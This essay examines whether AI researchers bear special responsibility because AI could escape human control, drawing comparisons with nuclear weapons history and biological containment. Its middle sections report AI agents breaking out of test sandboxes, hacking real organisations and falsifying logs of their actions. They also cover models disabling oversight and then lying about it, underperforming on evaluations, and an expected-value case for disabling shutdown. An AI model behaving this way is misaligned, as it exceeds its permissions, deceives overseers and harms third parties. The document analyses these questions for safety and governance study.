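Adding safeguards can create new dangers, as the political scientist Scott Sagan found in *The Limits of Safety* (1993). He describes a night during the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962 when a guard at an air base in Duluth, Minnesota, shot at an intruder climbing the fence, probably a bear, and set off the sabotage alarm. At a base in Wisconsin, faulty wiring triggered the alarm that ordered pilots to take off instead. Believing that war had begun, they ran to fighters carrying nuclear weapons, and an officer drove onto the runway to stop them. Sagan was testing two theories of accidents. The first holds that good organisations can run dangerous technology almost without failure, and the second that serious accidents are eventually inevitable in complicated systems whose parts affect each other quickly. He had expected the nuclear record to favour the first theory,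 but found that it fitted the second better.

A false alarm might have started a war on 26 September 1983. A new Soviet satellite system reported one missile launch from the United States and then four more. Stanislav Petrov, the duty officer, had no authority to fire anything, but his report would have gone up the chain of command to people who did. He told his superiors that the alarm was false. As David Hoffman recounts in *The Dead Hand* (2009), Petrov reasoned that nobody would start a nuclear war with five missiles, and the ground radars had not detected any. The alarm was later traced to sunlight reflected off clouds.

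If Soviet leaders had launched their missiles that night, premise 1 would have been literally true, because people would have decided to use the weapons. But they would have believed they were already under attack. A leader with a few minutes to respond to an apparent attack chooses much less freely than one who plans a war, so less of the blame passes to him as an intervening agent. The engineers who built the warning system would have had a large part in the result, even though they didn't build the weapons.

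The Soviet Union also came close to removing that last choice. Hoffman describes Perimeter, a semi-automatic system that began duty in the mid-1980s. Soviet leaders could switch it on in a crisis. If sensors then detected nuclear explosions on Soviet territory and the links to the high command went dead, a few duty officers in a deep bunker could launch rockets that would fly across the country and radio launch orders to the surviving missiles. The designers considered a fully automatic version, but the Soviet leadership decided against it. People stayed in control of the order partly because of that decision, since nothing about nuclear weapons guarantees human control.

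### The scientists' control over their own work

Even when the bomb stayed under human control, the people who had made it seldom controlled it. A few physicists had acted before the bomb existed, such as Szilard, who campaigned for secrecy, and Joseph Rotblat, who left the Manhattan Project. The best-known attempt by scientists to influence how their government used the bomb came in June 1945 from the project's laboratory in Chicago.

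Franck, Hughes and colleagues (1945), in *The Franck Report*, asked the American government to demonstrate the bomb to representatives of the United Nations, in a desert or on a barren island, before considering its use on Japan. The United States might still use it on Japan afterwards if the United Nations and the American public approved, perhaps after an ultimatum. They thought a surprise attack would destroy the trust needed for an international agreement to control nuclear weapons. Without an agreement, they expected an arms race to begin no later than the morning after the weapons were first shown to exist. Secrecy wouldn't prevent the race, because scientists elsewhere knew the basic physics, and neither would trying to corner the world's uranium. They estimated that other countries could overcome the American lead in three or four years. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb in August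 1949, four years after the report.

The committee also argued that nuclear scientists had a stricter duty than earlier scientists, who could disclaim direct responsibility for how people used their discoveries. Nuclear scientists could not, because the danger was so much greater and science could promise no effective protection against it. They also knew of a grave danger "of which the rest of mankind is unaware", which gave them a duty to speak. These reasons don't depend on the bomb doing harm by itself, and the committee thought they were enough even though the government would still decide whether to use it. If the committee was right, AI researchers who face a danger as large may have just as heavy a duty whether or not their systems can escape human control. Anyone who argues that the possibility of escape gives them a special responsibility would then have to show that they owe even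 more.

James Franck, the committee's chairman, took the report to Washington. The Atomic Heritage Foundation says that an aide to Henry Stimson, the Secretary of War, falsely told him Stimson was out of town, so he left it with an assistant. Army censors later blacked out one sentence and altered others. They changed a statement that the decision should not be left to "military tacticians alone" so that it referred to military tactics instead of tacticians.

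Along with soldiers and politicians, a panel of four leading project scientists, including Oppenheimer, rejected the advice. As *The Manhattan Project* recounts, the panel concluded that no technical demonstration would persuade Japan to surrender, and added that scientists had no special competence to solve the political and military problems raised by the bomb. This comes close to the isolationism that Guillemin later defended, except that the panel had just given its own opinion on using the bomb.

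Szilard, who had served on Franck's committee, then wrote a petition to President Truman, and 70 people at the Chicago laboratory signed the version dated 17 July. The signatories asked for less than the Franck Report had. They wanted Truman not to use the bomb unless the United States had published in detail the terms it would impose on Japan and Japan, knowing those terms, had refused to surrender. They also asked him to consider the moral responsibilities involved when he decided. The petition went through official channels, and General Leslie Groves, the army officer in charge of the project, held it until 1 August before sending it to Stimson's office. The order to drop the bombs had gone out on 25 July, and there is no evidence that Truman saw the petition.

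Scientists in official positions did not necessarily have more success. Oppenheimer chaired the committee of scientists that advised the US Atomic Energy Commission. After the Soviet test in 1949, the committee opposed a crash programme to build a hydrogen bomb, but Truman approved one in January 1950. Scientists could not decide whether their country should have hydrogen bombs, but they still controlled much of the daily work. During the 1954 tests, two of the men in charge cancelled what might have been the largest explosion the United States ever set off, although the device was already assembled on site. The success of the Bravo test had made the device's design obsolete, and they saw too little reason to go ahead.

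### The arms race

Some writers think governments lost control as well. They argue that each side built weapons mainly because it feared what the other was building, so the total grew far beyond what either needed. The hydrogen bomb fits this account well. The Soviet atomic test of 1949 helped persuade Truman to approve it. When the Soviet Union tested a fusion device small enough for an aircraft to carry in August 1953, the United States hurried to produce a usable weapon of its own, and the Castle Bravo test was part of that effort.

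Herbert York, a physicist who took part in the 1954 tests and directed the country's second weapons laboratory, thought the race was also weakening control of the weapons themselves. In *Race to Oblivion* (1970) he argued that faster and more complicated weapons left less time to decide, so the power to start a nuclear war was passing from statesmen to junior officers and eventually to machines. Solly Zuckerman, a former chief scientific adviser to the British government, put much of the blame on the scientists. In *Nuclear Illusion and Reality* (1982) he described how scientists in weapons laboratories thought up new systems and then gave governments reasons for wanting them. If he was right, scientists kept more influence after 1945 than the fate of the Franck Report suggests, and they bear more responsibility.

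An arms race can produce a result that nobody wanted, but it consists of human decisions, such as Truman's, and leaders can make different ones. The Federation of American Scientists estimates that the world had about 70,000 nuclear warheads in 1986 and has about 12,000 today. It is hard to say that the race escaped human control when people have reversed most of it, although the remaining weapons could still kill hundreds of millions. The race was out of control in the sense that no government could end it alone. A race between AI companies could be out of control in the same way, even if every AI system did what its owner wanted.

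### What is left of premise 1

Premise 1 is false as it stands. A bomb could have exploded over North Carolina without anyone deciding to detonate it, and a false satellite warning caused by clouds could start a nuclear war. Nuclear explosions also can't be undone, and fallout from Castle Bravo made some islands uninhabitable for years, so irreversible harm is not unique to AI.

A nuclear weapon does not copy itself, pursue a goal or resist being dismantled. The unexploded bombs at Goldsboro stayed where they fell until a bomb disposal team took them apart. If a bomb goes off by accident, the damage may be appalling, but the yield and the wind limit it. The accident leads to nuclear war only if people mistake it for an attack and fire back, and they may still stop to check, as Petrov did. A defensible version of premise 1 would therefore be that a nuclear weapon can do terrible harm by accident,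 but it cannot keep doing harm against people's efforts to stop it, and a nuclear war needs people to keep making decisions.

This narrows the contrast with AI. Weapons designers already had a duty to prevent harm that nobody intended, and they would have been partly at fault if a flawed switch had caused a detonation the president never ordered. AI researchers would have a further duty only if their systems could act in ways that no bomb can, and so could thwart attempts to fix a mistake.

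Recent critics of the nuclear comparison point to other differences. Gibbons (2026), in *The Manhattan Project Mindset*, compares the American president, who alone can order a nuclear launch, with the heads of AI companies, who similarly decide alone to release models that might eventually harm millions of people. She points out that a nuclear weapon does its harm directly, whereas a released model does harm "downstream", when people use it maliciously. This is almost the reverse of the contrast in the argument from escape, because the president makes the last decision before the harm, while the head of an AI company makes an early one and an unknown user makes the last. So when the danger is misuse, an AI researcher's work is separated from the harm by at least as many people as a Manhattan Project physicist's was. But the physicist knew who would get the bomb and could try to petition him.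 A company that releases a model to the public doesn't know who most of the later decision-makers will be, so it has to take more of its precautions before release. Klyman and Piliero add that once a developer publishes a model openly, very little can stop it from spreading.

*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that look to nuclear history for lessons about AI. Some of the differences they discuss between the two technologies, such as the difficulty of inspecting software, matter more to people drafting treaties than to individual researchers, but two have more to do with responsibility. First, people broadly agreed after Hiroshima about what a nuclear weapon could do, while experts still disagree about the risks of AI, which makes it harder to say what a researcher ought to foresee. Second, governments controlled nuclear weapons from early on, whereas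 private companies lead the development of AI. Klyman and Piliero count 51 notable AI models produced by companies in 2023 and two by governments. Many AI researchers therefore have to persuade only their employer, though that may not be much easier than pleading with a government that had already taken over their work, as the Chicago physicists had to do.

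## What it means for an AI system to escape human control

According to premise 2, an advanced AI system could keep doing harm while people try to stop it, which no nuclear weapon can do. But software often fails and people usually fix it, so the premise needs a definition of escape that excludes ordinary failures.

### Escape, malfunction and handover

*International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a review written with guidance from more than 100 experts, defines loss of control as AI systems operating "outside of anyone's control" when regaining control is "either extremely costly or impossible". If a gang steals an AI system and uses it for fraud, this is misuse rather than loss of control, because the gang controls the system even though its owners do not. The definition also covers cases in which people could regain control only through ruinous measures,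 such as shutting down every data centre in a country.

The review distinguishes active from passive loss of control. In the active kind, the system itself undermines control, perhaps by hiding what it does or resisting shutdown. In the passive kind, people rely on AI for so many decisions that they no longer really make them. This report uses "escape" to mean the active kind.

- A malfunction is a plain mistake, such as deleting the wrong file.
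- An unauthorised action goes beyond what people permitted the system to do, but they can still stop it.
- A gradual handover is passive loss of control, which people bring about by their own choices, usually a little at a time.

Malfunctions are common. In *Replication of Agentic Security Events*, a study summarised by the Japanese site HeadTopics, researchers at Texas A&M University rebuilt reported accidents with AI agents as 108 offline tests. In 62 of them, there was no attacker, and the agent was doing its assigned job when it overlooked an ordinary trap, such as a payment in a different unit or a test database that was also the live one. Repeating a rule such as "do not change this" in the instructions did not prevent most of the damage. Such accidents can be expensive, but an agent that deletes a database by mistake does not stop its owner from restoring a backup.

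The line between handover and escape is less clear. A bank that has handed its loan decisions to software and dismissed everyone who knew how to judge a loan may need years to take the job back, even though the software has done nothing to prevent it. The Institute for Security and Technology's *AI Loss of Control Risk* grades loss of control by severity, up to a level at which corrective measures no longer work, and expects it to come gradually. A handover could also make an escape easier by giving AI systems access to things that matter. But bankers, generals and voters make most of the choices in a handover, so a handover is weak evidence that AI researchers are the last people with a choice to make.

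Some definitions are broader. Hindustan Times' *‘Significant loss of control’* reports that a United Nations scientific panel defines loss of control as people being unable to reliably direct, constrain or stop an autonomous AI system. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, says that "significant loss of control events" are already happening. These events may meet the panel's definition but not the review's, because people can fail to control a system reliably and still regain control later.

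### Why an AI system might escape

The argument that escape is possible starts with training. Training rewards a model for scoring well on some measure, which rarely matches exactly what the designers want. Bengio and colleagues describe an experiment in which feedback from human evaluators made AI systems better at convincing the evaluators that their answers were correct, but no better at giving correct answers. A model can also learn the wrong goal when the measure is a good one. Other researchers trained an agent to collect a coin that always lay in the same place, so going to that place earned the same reward as going for the coin. When they moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the old spot.

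A "goal" here means an outcome that a system's behaviour tends to bring about, whether or not the system has wishes or consciousness. Very different goals may require the same intermediate steps. The computer scientist Steve Omohundro argued in *The Basic AI Drives* (2008) that a capable system would tend to gather resources and protect itself whatever its final goal was, and the philosopher Nick Bostrom developed the point in *Superintelligence* (2014). In Russell's example, a robot sent to fetch coffee has no instinct for survival, but it cannot complete the task if somebody switches it off.

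Suppose an agent scores 1 for finishing its task and 0 otherwise. If it keeps running, it finishes with probability *q*, but there is a probability *p* that someone switches it off first. If it leaves the switch alone, its expected score is (1 − *p*)*q*. If it can disable the switch without penalty, its expected score is *q*, so it gains *pq*. The designers might subtract a penalty *c* whenever they catch it tampering. If they catch it with probability *d*, tampering still raises its expected score as long as *dc* is less than *pq*. With *p* = 0.1, *q* = 0.5 and *c* = 1, they need to catch it more than 5 per cent of the time to remove the incentive. But *d* depends on how well people can follow what the agent is doing, and it may fall as agents become more capable.

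This assumes an agent that always picks whatever maximises its expected score. Under the same assumption, Alexander Turner and colleagues proved in *Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power* (2021) that in many simple decision problems, most possible goals make it best to keep options open, which often means avoiding shutdown. Trained neural networks are not perfect maximisers, so the theorem gives a reason to watch for this behaviour but does not prove that they will show it.

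A system that would gain from resisting its overseers can escape their control only if it is able to resist them. According to a review by Bengio and colleagues, it would need to evade oversight, carry out long plans and block attempts to regain control. They found early signs of some of these abilities in laboratories. When told to pursue a goal "at all costs", models disabled simulated oversight and then made false statements about it. Some models scored lower on tests of ability when researchers told them that high scores would lead to restrictions. One copied to new servers what researchers had presented as its own code and weights. But the models usually failed in basic ways or got caught, and they could not reliably pass the identity checks needed to rent computing power. Bengio and colleagues concluded in February 2026 that AI systems posed no immediate risk of loss of control.

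Finally, someone has to deploy the system where it can do damage. A customer service chatbot has few opportunities to escape, while an agent with access to cloud computing has more. People decide where to deploy a system, though competition may push them to decide carelessly.

People can stop an AI system by unplugging it only if somebody knows when to do so, the shutdown reaches every copy, and people can manage without whatever the system was running. Wiener worried about the first condition in 1960, and Joy's self-copying robots would break the second. A gradual handover to AI would make the third hardest to meet. Druzin, Boute and Ramsden (2025), in *Confronting Catastrophic Risk*, note that the European Union's AI Act requires a way to deactivate certain systems safely, but they regard its effectiveness in practice as debatable.

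To cause harm on the scale of a nuclear weapon, the system would also have to disable something millions of lives depend on, or produce a weapon, while people were trying to stop it. This is the most speculative part of premise 2, because nobody has seen anything close to it.

### The incidents of 2026

In May 2026, OpenAI was training several research models that it did not plan to release. It ran many of the agents in sandboxes (isolated virtual computers) with no internet access and no way to communicate with each other. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) recounts how the agents found ways to reach the internet and message each other. One of the company's teams noticed some of this in late May, but the people who dealt with a resulting server failure in early July did not understand what it meant. They rebuilt the server, which happened to wipe the agents' messages,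 and restarted the tests. The agents had a new message board by 8 July.

The tests asked each agent to break into a piece of software and retrieve a hidden text as proof. Many of the tasks may have been impossible. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and these made up 93 per cent of the tasks agents discussed on the board. Between 11 and 13 July, agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that runs a platform where developers share AI models and data. They gained control of servers and obtained passwords and a limited amount of private data.

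OpenAI let three outside researchers investigate: two from METR, which tests AI models for dangerous abilities, and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) found that roughly 1,200 agents had used the board to send more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 of them had joined the attack. The researchers' independence was limited. They spent six days on the premises, relied on data that OpenAI supplied, and used AI agents, which they describe as often unreliable, for much of the reading. OpenAI could also redact non-public information, though they say it made no undisclosed redactions that were important to their conclusions.

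The two accounts differ about the purpose of the attack. OpenAI stresses that the agents were looking for solutions to their tasks, while Wijk and colleagues think they were mainly trying to find out how the automatic scoring worked. Most agents already had the hidden text but assumed the scorer would check how they had obtained it. Like Wiener's bottle factory, they kept producing something nobody wanted, and it could not have raised their scores because OpenAI's version of the scorer made no such check.

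Some agents recognised in their written reasoning that the attack was outside their task. One called it "arguably unauthorized" and carried on. Others refused to join, and one wrote of the attack, "clearly unethical. We won't." A few took destructive action to stop the transfer of private data.

Hugging Face caught and contained the intrusion before it knew the source, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. Philipp Dubach, summarising the company's own reconstruction, writes that it cut off the agents' access on 13 July. Many of the agents' runs had already ended the day before, for reasons the investigators could not establish. But OpenAI noticed nothing until 19 July, and in the meantime agents had gained administrator access to one of its research clusters. OpenAI then began stopping the test runs and later quarantined the weights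 of the model mainly responsible.

The news led Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, to review 141,006 of its own test runs. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that in six of these runs, the earliest in April, Claude broke into the systems of three real organisations. Claude's task was to find a hidden text on a simulated network, and its instructions stated that it had no internet access. Anthropic and its testing partner had mistakenly given it access, so the models did not have to break out of the test environment to reach real systems.

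The three models responded differently to signs that their targets were real. Opus 4.7 recognised in all four of its runs that the system was real and kept attacking. Mythos 5 noted that its plan would not be acceptable on the real internet, but then concluded again that it was in a simulation. It put malicious software in a public code library, where 15 real systems ran it before the library's own security removed it after about an hour. The third, a research model, concluded that its target was real and stopped by itself. Anthropic ended all its cybersecurity tests on 23 July, the day its review found the first suspicious runs. The two organisations Anthropic was initially able to reach had not noticed anything.

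In another case, an OpenAI research agent gained access in June to a government portal for statistics on Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, according to Tribune Online's *What Happens When Autonomous AI Agents Go Rogue?* YAC News' *OpenAI's Agents Went Rogue and Broke Into Government Systems Across Three Continents* (2026) describes what appears to be the same case, reporting that Australia began a forensic investigation after an agent read non-public files and wrote files to an internal government server. These second-hand reports leave the extent of the damage uncertain, but they describe an agent exceeding its permissions rather than one that people tried and failed to stop.

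METR has documented dozens of such cases across all the major AI companies, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations*. In September, Mills (2026), in *Scoop*, reported that OpenAI, Anthropic and security researchers were investigating tens of thousands of security incidents. California sued OpenAI on 16 November, alleging that the company had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing and had made only 27 of these cases public. The claims are unproven, and IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI After Rogue AI Agents Hacked Hugging Face* notes that the figure does not mean 80 successful attacks. Two days later, OpenAI disclosed that an agent had written, but never run, programs to secretly copy outgoing email to an unauthorised recipient.

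These were unauthorised actions, not escapes from human control in the sense defined here, although newspapers often say that agents "escaped" their sandboxes. The Anthropic cases come close to malfunctions, since the models had instructions to attack something and false information about what was real. That excuse is weaker for Opus 4.7, which continued after recognising that its target was real. The owners could not undo the exposure of stolen files, but they could change their passwords and repair their servers, and there is no evidence that agents kept running after people tried to stop them.

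OpenAI could have stopped its agents at any time between 13 and 19 July but, like Wiener's operator, it did not know it needed to. Verma (2026), in *Containing AI Agents Is Not the Same as Controlling Them*, argues that the ability to detect loss of control has not kept up with what AI systems can do. Detection may also not be enough. California alleges that on 20 September, after OpenAI had tightened its security, the company detected an agent outside its sandbox within minutes, but that the training run continued for another two hours before anyone intervened.

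### The case against escape

In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor make the most developed case that people will stay in control. They compare AI to electricity and the internet, which changed the world over decades while people and institutions adapted. They distinguish a system's capability from its power, meaning what it is in a position to change. They argue that a system gets power only if people give it some, and that people seldom hand important work to a machine that has not proved itself on less important work. A system that took its orders too literally would fail at small jobs long before anyone trusted it with a power station. Companies can also limit a system's permissions, monitor and audit it, and install devices that cut it off when something goes wrong, so safety does not depend on getting its goals right.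 They regard catastrophe from a misaligned system, one whose goals conflict with what people want, as by far the most speculative of the risks they consider. Both also contributed to the 2026 safety review, Kapoor as a writer and Narayanan as a senior adviser.

The Hugging Face attack is a problem for the claim that power has to be given, because nobody gave those agents access to another company's servers, or even to each other. But it fits the authors' view of safety fairly well. OpenAI had run the tests without many of the protections it gives its public products. In later experiments, running the agents in the standard ChatGPT set-up could reduce their tendency to break into infrastructure by a factor of more than 100. The company also says its current monitoring would have alerted staff more than a day before the breach, though it made that judgement in hindsight, when it knew what to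 look for. Hugging Face stopped the intrusion with much the same defences it would have used against a human attacker.

The main disagreement is about whether such defences can keep up. Wijk and colleagues found that agents had worked on ways to falsify the records of their own actions, and had succeeded in small ways in about 7 per cent of the transcripts examined. That was too little to hide the attack, but it is a reason to worry about any plan for control that depends on reading those records. The attack also made part of the February review out of date. According to the review, agents could not yet operate by themselves for long, but five months later hundreds of them worked together for days.

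Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award for his work on neural networks, is confident for a different reason. In *Don't Fear the Terminator* (2019), he and the neuroscientist Anthony Zador argued that people confuse intelligence with the drive to dominate. Animals evolved to survive and compete, whereas a machine has only the drives its designers build in. LeCun would build machines that plan their actions by minimising an explicit objective that includes limits on harmful behaviour. He argues that such machines would be controllable by design because they could not take actions that broke these limits.

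Russell's coffee robot is a reply to the first argument, because the robot would resist shutdown without any drive to survive. In a 2019 public exchange with Russell, LeCun answered that only someone very foolish would build a powerful machine like that without safeguards in its objective. LeCun's design avoids one weakness of the penalty in the algebra above, because its objective would penalize tampering whether or not anyone caught the machine. But designers would have to specify correctly everything the machine must not do, which is the difficulty Wiener started from.

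LeCun's argument also gives little comfort about existing systems, because he has said that today's language models are not controllable, and companies are building their agents on them. The July agents showed some of the behaviour that Omohundro predicted. OpenAI reports that some stopped working on their own tasks and began to collect passwords and access that might be useful to the group. But there is no evidence that they tried to avoid being switched off, and Anthropic says that none of its models tried to copy itself elsewhere. The incidents therefore count against the idea that machines will seek only what their designers intended, but they leave open whether such machines would try to preserve themselves.

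Other critics object to the language itself. Techdirt's *AI Agents Are Not Going “Rogue”* (2026) calls the word "rogue" an unhelpful anthropomorphism that makes good headlines and obscures the issues. A Hugging Face employee who helped write its report told Fortune (2026) that the agent "wasn't trying to break things" and had behaved somewhat cautiously. This usefully corrects stories about malevolent machines, but premise 2 does not require malevolence, and an agent can break into a company without it, simply to pass a test.

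In *We're all going to die, but not from AI* (October 2026), the science writer Philip Ball argues that the AI industry imposed the story that AI could destroy humanity. He writes that the public has learned to assume that the people who build the technology must know best, and that companies have exploited this by cultivating a myth of brilliant men whose creations are beyond ordinary understanding. On this account, talk of the danger helps promote the product. Ball objects less to estimates of the probability of disaster than to how the industry has framed the question.

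He has a point about expertise, since knowing how to train a model does not make someone an authority on how governments, armies or power companies would respond to a dangerous one. A company can also promote its product by warning about it, and OpenAI does advertise how capable its models are when it calls the events of July a "warning shot". But OpenAI is not the only source for the account of the attack. Hugging Face reported the intrusion to the police before it knew who was responsible, and California is using the incident as evidence against OpenAI. In *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, one of the outside investigators, giving a personal view, calls the attack a major warning shot and perhaps the last one people will get.

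Ball's suspicion is more justified when people extrapolate. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, wrote in September that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm of agents might take over the entire internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. When failures hit Microsoft, an American bank and air traffic in November, the US Secretary of Homeland Security passed on a contact's theory that superintelligence might be to blame. Investigators and the companies traced the failures to a network-capacity problem, a software bug and the installation of a router, according to IBTimes UK's *Rogue AI Agents Spark Cyber Fears*. If it did only economic damage, Amodei's swarm would be far less destructive than a nuclear war, though an attack on hospitals or power grids could also kill people.

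Premise 2 is only that an advanced AI system *could* do such harm, so a sceptic cannot refute it by showing that the harm is unlikely. The sceptic would have to show that people will always be able to stop the system in time, which has been harder to argue since July. But a bare possibility is not enough to establish a strict duty, since almost any powerful technology might conceivably end in disaster. The incidents make it much more credible that AI agents can do serious harm that nobody chose. They give less support to the claim that people might be unable to stop such a system in time, because people regained control in every case once they knew they had to.

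## Organisms that spread on their own

Nobody can switch off a virus the way OpenAI could stop its agents by ending their test runs. A dangerous organism accidentally released from a laboratory may cause unintended harm and keep causing it while people try to stop it. Biologists therefore faced something like escape from human control long before AI researchers did, and they had to decide what they owed other people because of it.

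### Between the bomb and AI

Small leaks from laboratories are common. The Scientist's *Mirror Bacteria Research Poses Significant Risks, Dozens of Scientists Warn* reports hundreds of possible releases a year, which lead to at least one or two detected infections. People can end many outbreaks with quarantine and vaccines, but a virus that spreads easily enough may never go away.

A gene drive spreads through breeding instead of infection. An animal normally passes each of its two copies of a gene to about half its offspring. A gene drive is a stretch of DNA that cuts the matching chromosome, and the cell repairs the cut by copying the drive into the gap, so most of the offspring inherit it. Suppose that a share *p* of the gene copies in a population carry the drive, and that the copying works in a fraction *e* of the animals that inherit it from one parent. If animals mate at random and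 the drive does them no harm, the share in the next generation is

*p*′ = *p* + *e* × *p*(1 − *p*)

For an ordinary gene, *e* is 0 and the share stays the same. If *e* is 0.9, a drive that starts at 1 per cent passes 50 per cent in seven generations and 99 per cent in ten. Ten generations of mosquitoes could take less than a year. Researchers hope to use gene drives to eliminate the mosquitoes that carry malaria, but a few escaped insects might change a wild species before anyone had agreed to it.

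Mirror bacteria do not exist yet. Many molecules in living things could come in two forms that mirror each other, like a left and a right hand, but life uses almost only left-handed amino acids and right-handed sugars. A mirror bacterium would have all of these reversed. Antibodies and digestive enzymes fit the usual forms, so an immune system might fail to detect or destroy it, and so might the viruses and amoebas that keep natural bacteria in check. It might still find food, because some natural bacteria can grow on nutrients that have no handedness, as one of the scientists who warned about mirror life explains in Scientific American's *Deadly ‘reverse’ cells can destroy us unless scientists stop them*.

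The table compares these organisms with a bomb and with an advanced AI system of the kind that premise 2 describes.

| | Needs a decision to do harm | Copies itself | Adapts | Acts against attempts to stop it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Atomic bomb | Usually, though accidents are possible | No | No | No |
| Laboratory pathogen | No, a leak is enough | Yes, inside a host | Yes, by evolving | No, though it may evolve resistance to drugs |
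| Gene drive | No, a few escaped animals may be enough | Yes, when its carriers breed | A little, though wild animals may also evolve resistance to it | No |
| Mirror bacterium (hypothetical) | No, a leak may be enough | Yes, perhaps even without a host | Yes, by evolving | No, though it may evolve resistance to drugs |
| Advanced AI system | No, if premise 2 is true | Possibly, if it can get access to suitable computers | Yes, by trying new methods during a task | Possibly |

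A biologist who made a mirror bacterium would be in much the same position as the AI researcher in the argument, since after a leak there would be nobody to petition to stop it. The bacterium would be worse in one respect, because it might live in soil and seawater, whereas an AI system needs computers and electricity, which people supply and could cut off with some disruption. So AI researchers are probably not the only people whose work could escape human control.

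### The pauses of 1974 and 2012

In the early 1970s, biologists learned to join DNA from different species and grow the result in bacteria. Many of the people using this recombinant DNA were biochemists, who had less experience than microbiologists in managing biological risks, according to *Biosafety and Biosecurity in Containment*. On 26 July 1974, a committee led by the biochemist Paul Berg published a letter asking scientists to put off two kinds of experiment. *Asilomar, Gene Cloning's Origins, and Its Commercial Fate* describes the first as giving bacteria resistance genes that their species did not already have, and the second as joining genes from animal viruses to plasmids, the small rings of DNA that bacteria copy and pass on. The committee also warned that joining other animal DNA to plasmids should not be done lightly, because such DNA often contains sequences found in tumour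 viruses. Herbert Boyer and Stanley Cohen, who had developed the method, also signed the letter.

The pause lasted seven months, until a conference at Asilomar in California in February 1975. The participants could not find out how risky the experiments were unless somebody did them. One participant, Philippe Kourilsky, said that the benefits and hazards were "locked up in concentric circles of ignorance". *Trust in Science*, which quotes him, adds that keeping research separate from release is especially difficult with microbes, since they spill easily and can multiply quickly once they are out.

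The participants decided that scientists should make containment an essential part of an experiment's design, and that its effectiveness should match the estimated risk as closely as possible. They set four levels of physical containment, which *CRISPR as agent* calls the most significant outcome of the meeting. They also recommended biological barriers, such as using bacteria too weak to live outside a laboratory. Most of the work then resumed. The feared epidemics never happened, and regulators later relaxed many of the rules.

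Holding back was fairly easy in 1974. Few laboratories could do these experiments, the letter described precisely which ones to avoid, and scientists had plenty of other work to do. There was also little money to lose, because the biotechnology industry hardly existed. Boyer co-founded Genentech, its first famous company, in 1976, after scientists had accepted the principle of containment.

The bird-flu pause of 2012 began in a less friendly atmosphere. The H5N1 virus had killed more than 60 per cent of the people known to have caught it, but it seldom spread from person to person. Two laboratories wanted to know which mutations would let it spread between mammals, so that health officials could watch for them. In September 2011, Ron Fouchier of the Erasmus Medical Center in the Netherlands announced that his team had produced a virus that spread between ferrets. Yoshihiro Kawaoka, who worked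 in Wisconsin and Tokyo, had similar results. The American government had funded both projects. *A bio-objects approach to biosecurity* recounts that in December the government's biosecurity advisers called for the two papers to be published without details of the methods.

The papers' main authors and 37 colleagues defended their research, but in January 2012 they agreed to stop some of it for 60 days because of the "intense public debate". *The Evolution of United States Governance Policies for Research Using Pathogens* gives the terms. They would do no research on highly pathogenic H5N1 "leading to the generation of viruses that are more transmissible in mammals". They would also do no experiments with live viruses already shown to spread between ferrets. They then extended the pause by almost eight months, after which three leading researchers called for work to resume, on the grounds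 that some countries had met the conditions for it. A year after the pause began, the original 39 signatories and one more declared it over. (*COVID‐19 and the gain of function debates* puts its length at more than eight months.)

As in 1974, the researchers were few, had no product to sell and could say exactly which experiments they were stopping. But they had found no other satisfactory way to answer their question, and they still thought the work was important. The pause gave governments time to write rules, and both papers appeared in full before it ended. The episode shows that scientists will delay work they believe in when the public objects, but it is weak evidence that they will abandon such work.

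### Containing gene drives

Gene-drive researchers had a reason to think about containment early, because one careless laboratory could affect everybody. In 2014, *Concerning RNA-guided gene drives for the alteration of wild populations* pointed out that the local or even the global community would share the consequences of a release. The paper called for a careful and fully transparent review before anyone worked with drives capable of spreading through wild populations. It said basic research could go ahead without that review if researchers either worked where the animal could not survive or find a mate (ecological containment) or built the drive so that it would not work in wild animals (molecular containment).

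The following year, a group of researchers proposed stricter rules for themselves. *Pathway to Deployment of Gene Drive Mosquitoes as a Potential Biocontrol Tool* cites the argument that every laboratory experiment should use at least two stringent confinement strategies, so that one remains if the other fails. Scientists at Imperial College London soon reported that they had complied. *A CRISPR-Cas9 Gene Drive System Targeting Female Reproduction in the Malaria Mosquito*, published in December 2015, describes how they kept their mosquitoes behind at least six doors and two levels of security card access, in a city too cold for the species.

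Other laboratories made the drives themselves safer. A split drive has its parts in different places in the genome, so offspring inherit only some of what it needs to spread. *Assessment of a Split Homing Based Gene Drive for Efficient Knockout* reports that researchers at the University of California, San Diego, kept full drives in a high-security facility and used split drives in an ordinary insect laboratory. A group at Cornell University built drives that cut only an artificial gene that wild flies lack, according to *Fitness effects of CRISPR endonucleases in Drosophila melanogaster populations*. These are scientists' own accounts of their precautions, and a careless laboratory would be less likely to publish one, but they show that the proposal affected what some laboratories did.

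Scientists gave up little by following the rules. They could learn a good deal from a split drive without risking the spread of a full one, and most of the field's funding came from charities and governments, not customers. Researchers have also proposed a reversal drive, which would overwrite the changes made by an unwanted drive. *Reflection on the Challenges, Accomplishments, and New Frontiers of Gene Drives* lists it among the ways to limit the damage after a release. But a reversal drive would also have to spread through the wild, so the prospect of using one does not justify carelessness with the original drive.

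### Refusing to make mirror bacteria

Mirror life now looks dangerous because an organism that nothing can eat or infect has little to keep its numbers down. Some scientists once thought that this lack of interaction with other living things would make it unusually safe. *From mRNA stabilisation to mirror life* recounts that the geneticist George Church and the writer Ed Regis, in their book *Regenesis*, imagined that it would contain itself. In December 2024, Church and 37 other scientists, several of whom had also hoped to create mirror life, published a warning in the journal *Science*.

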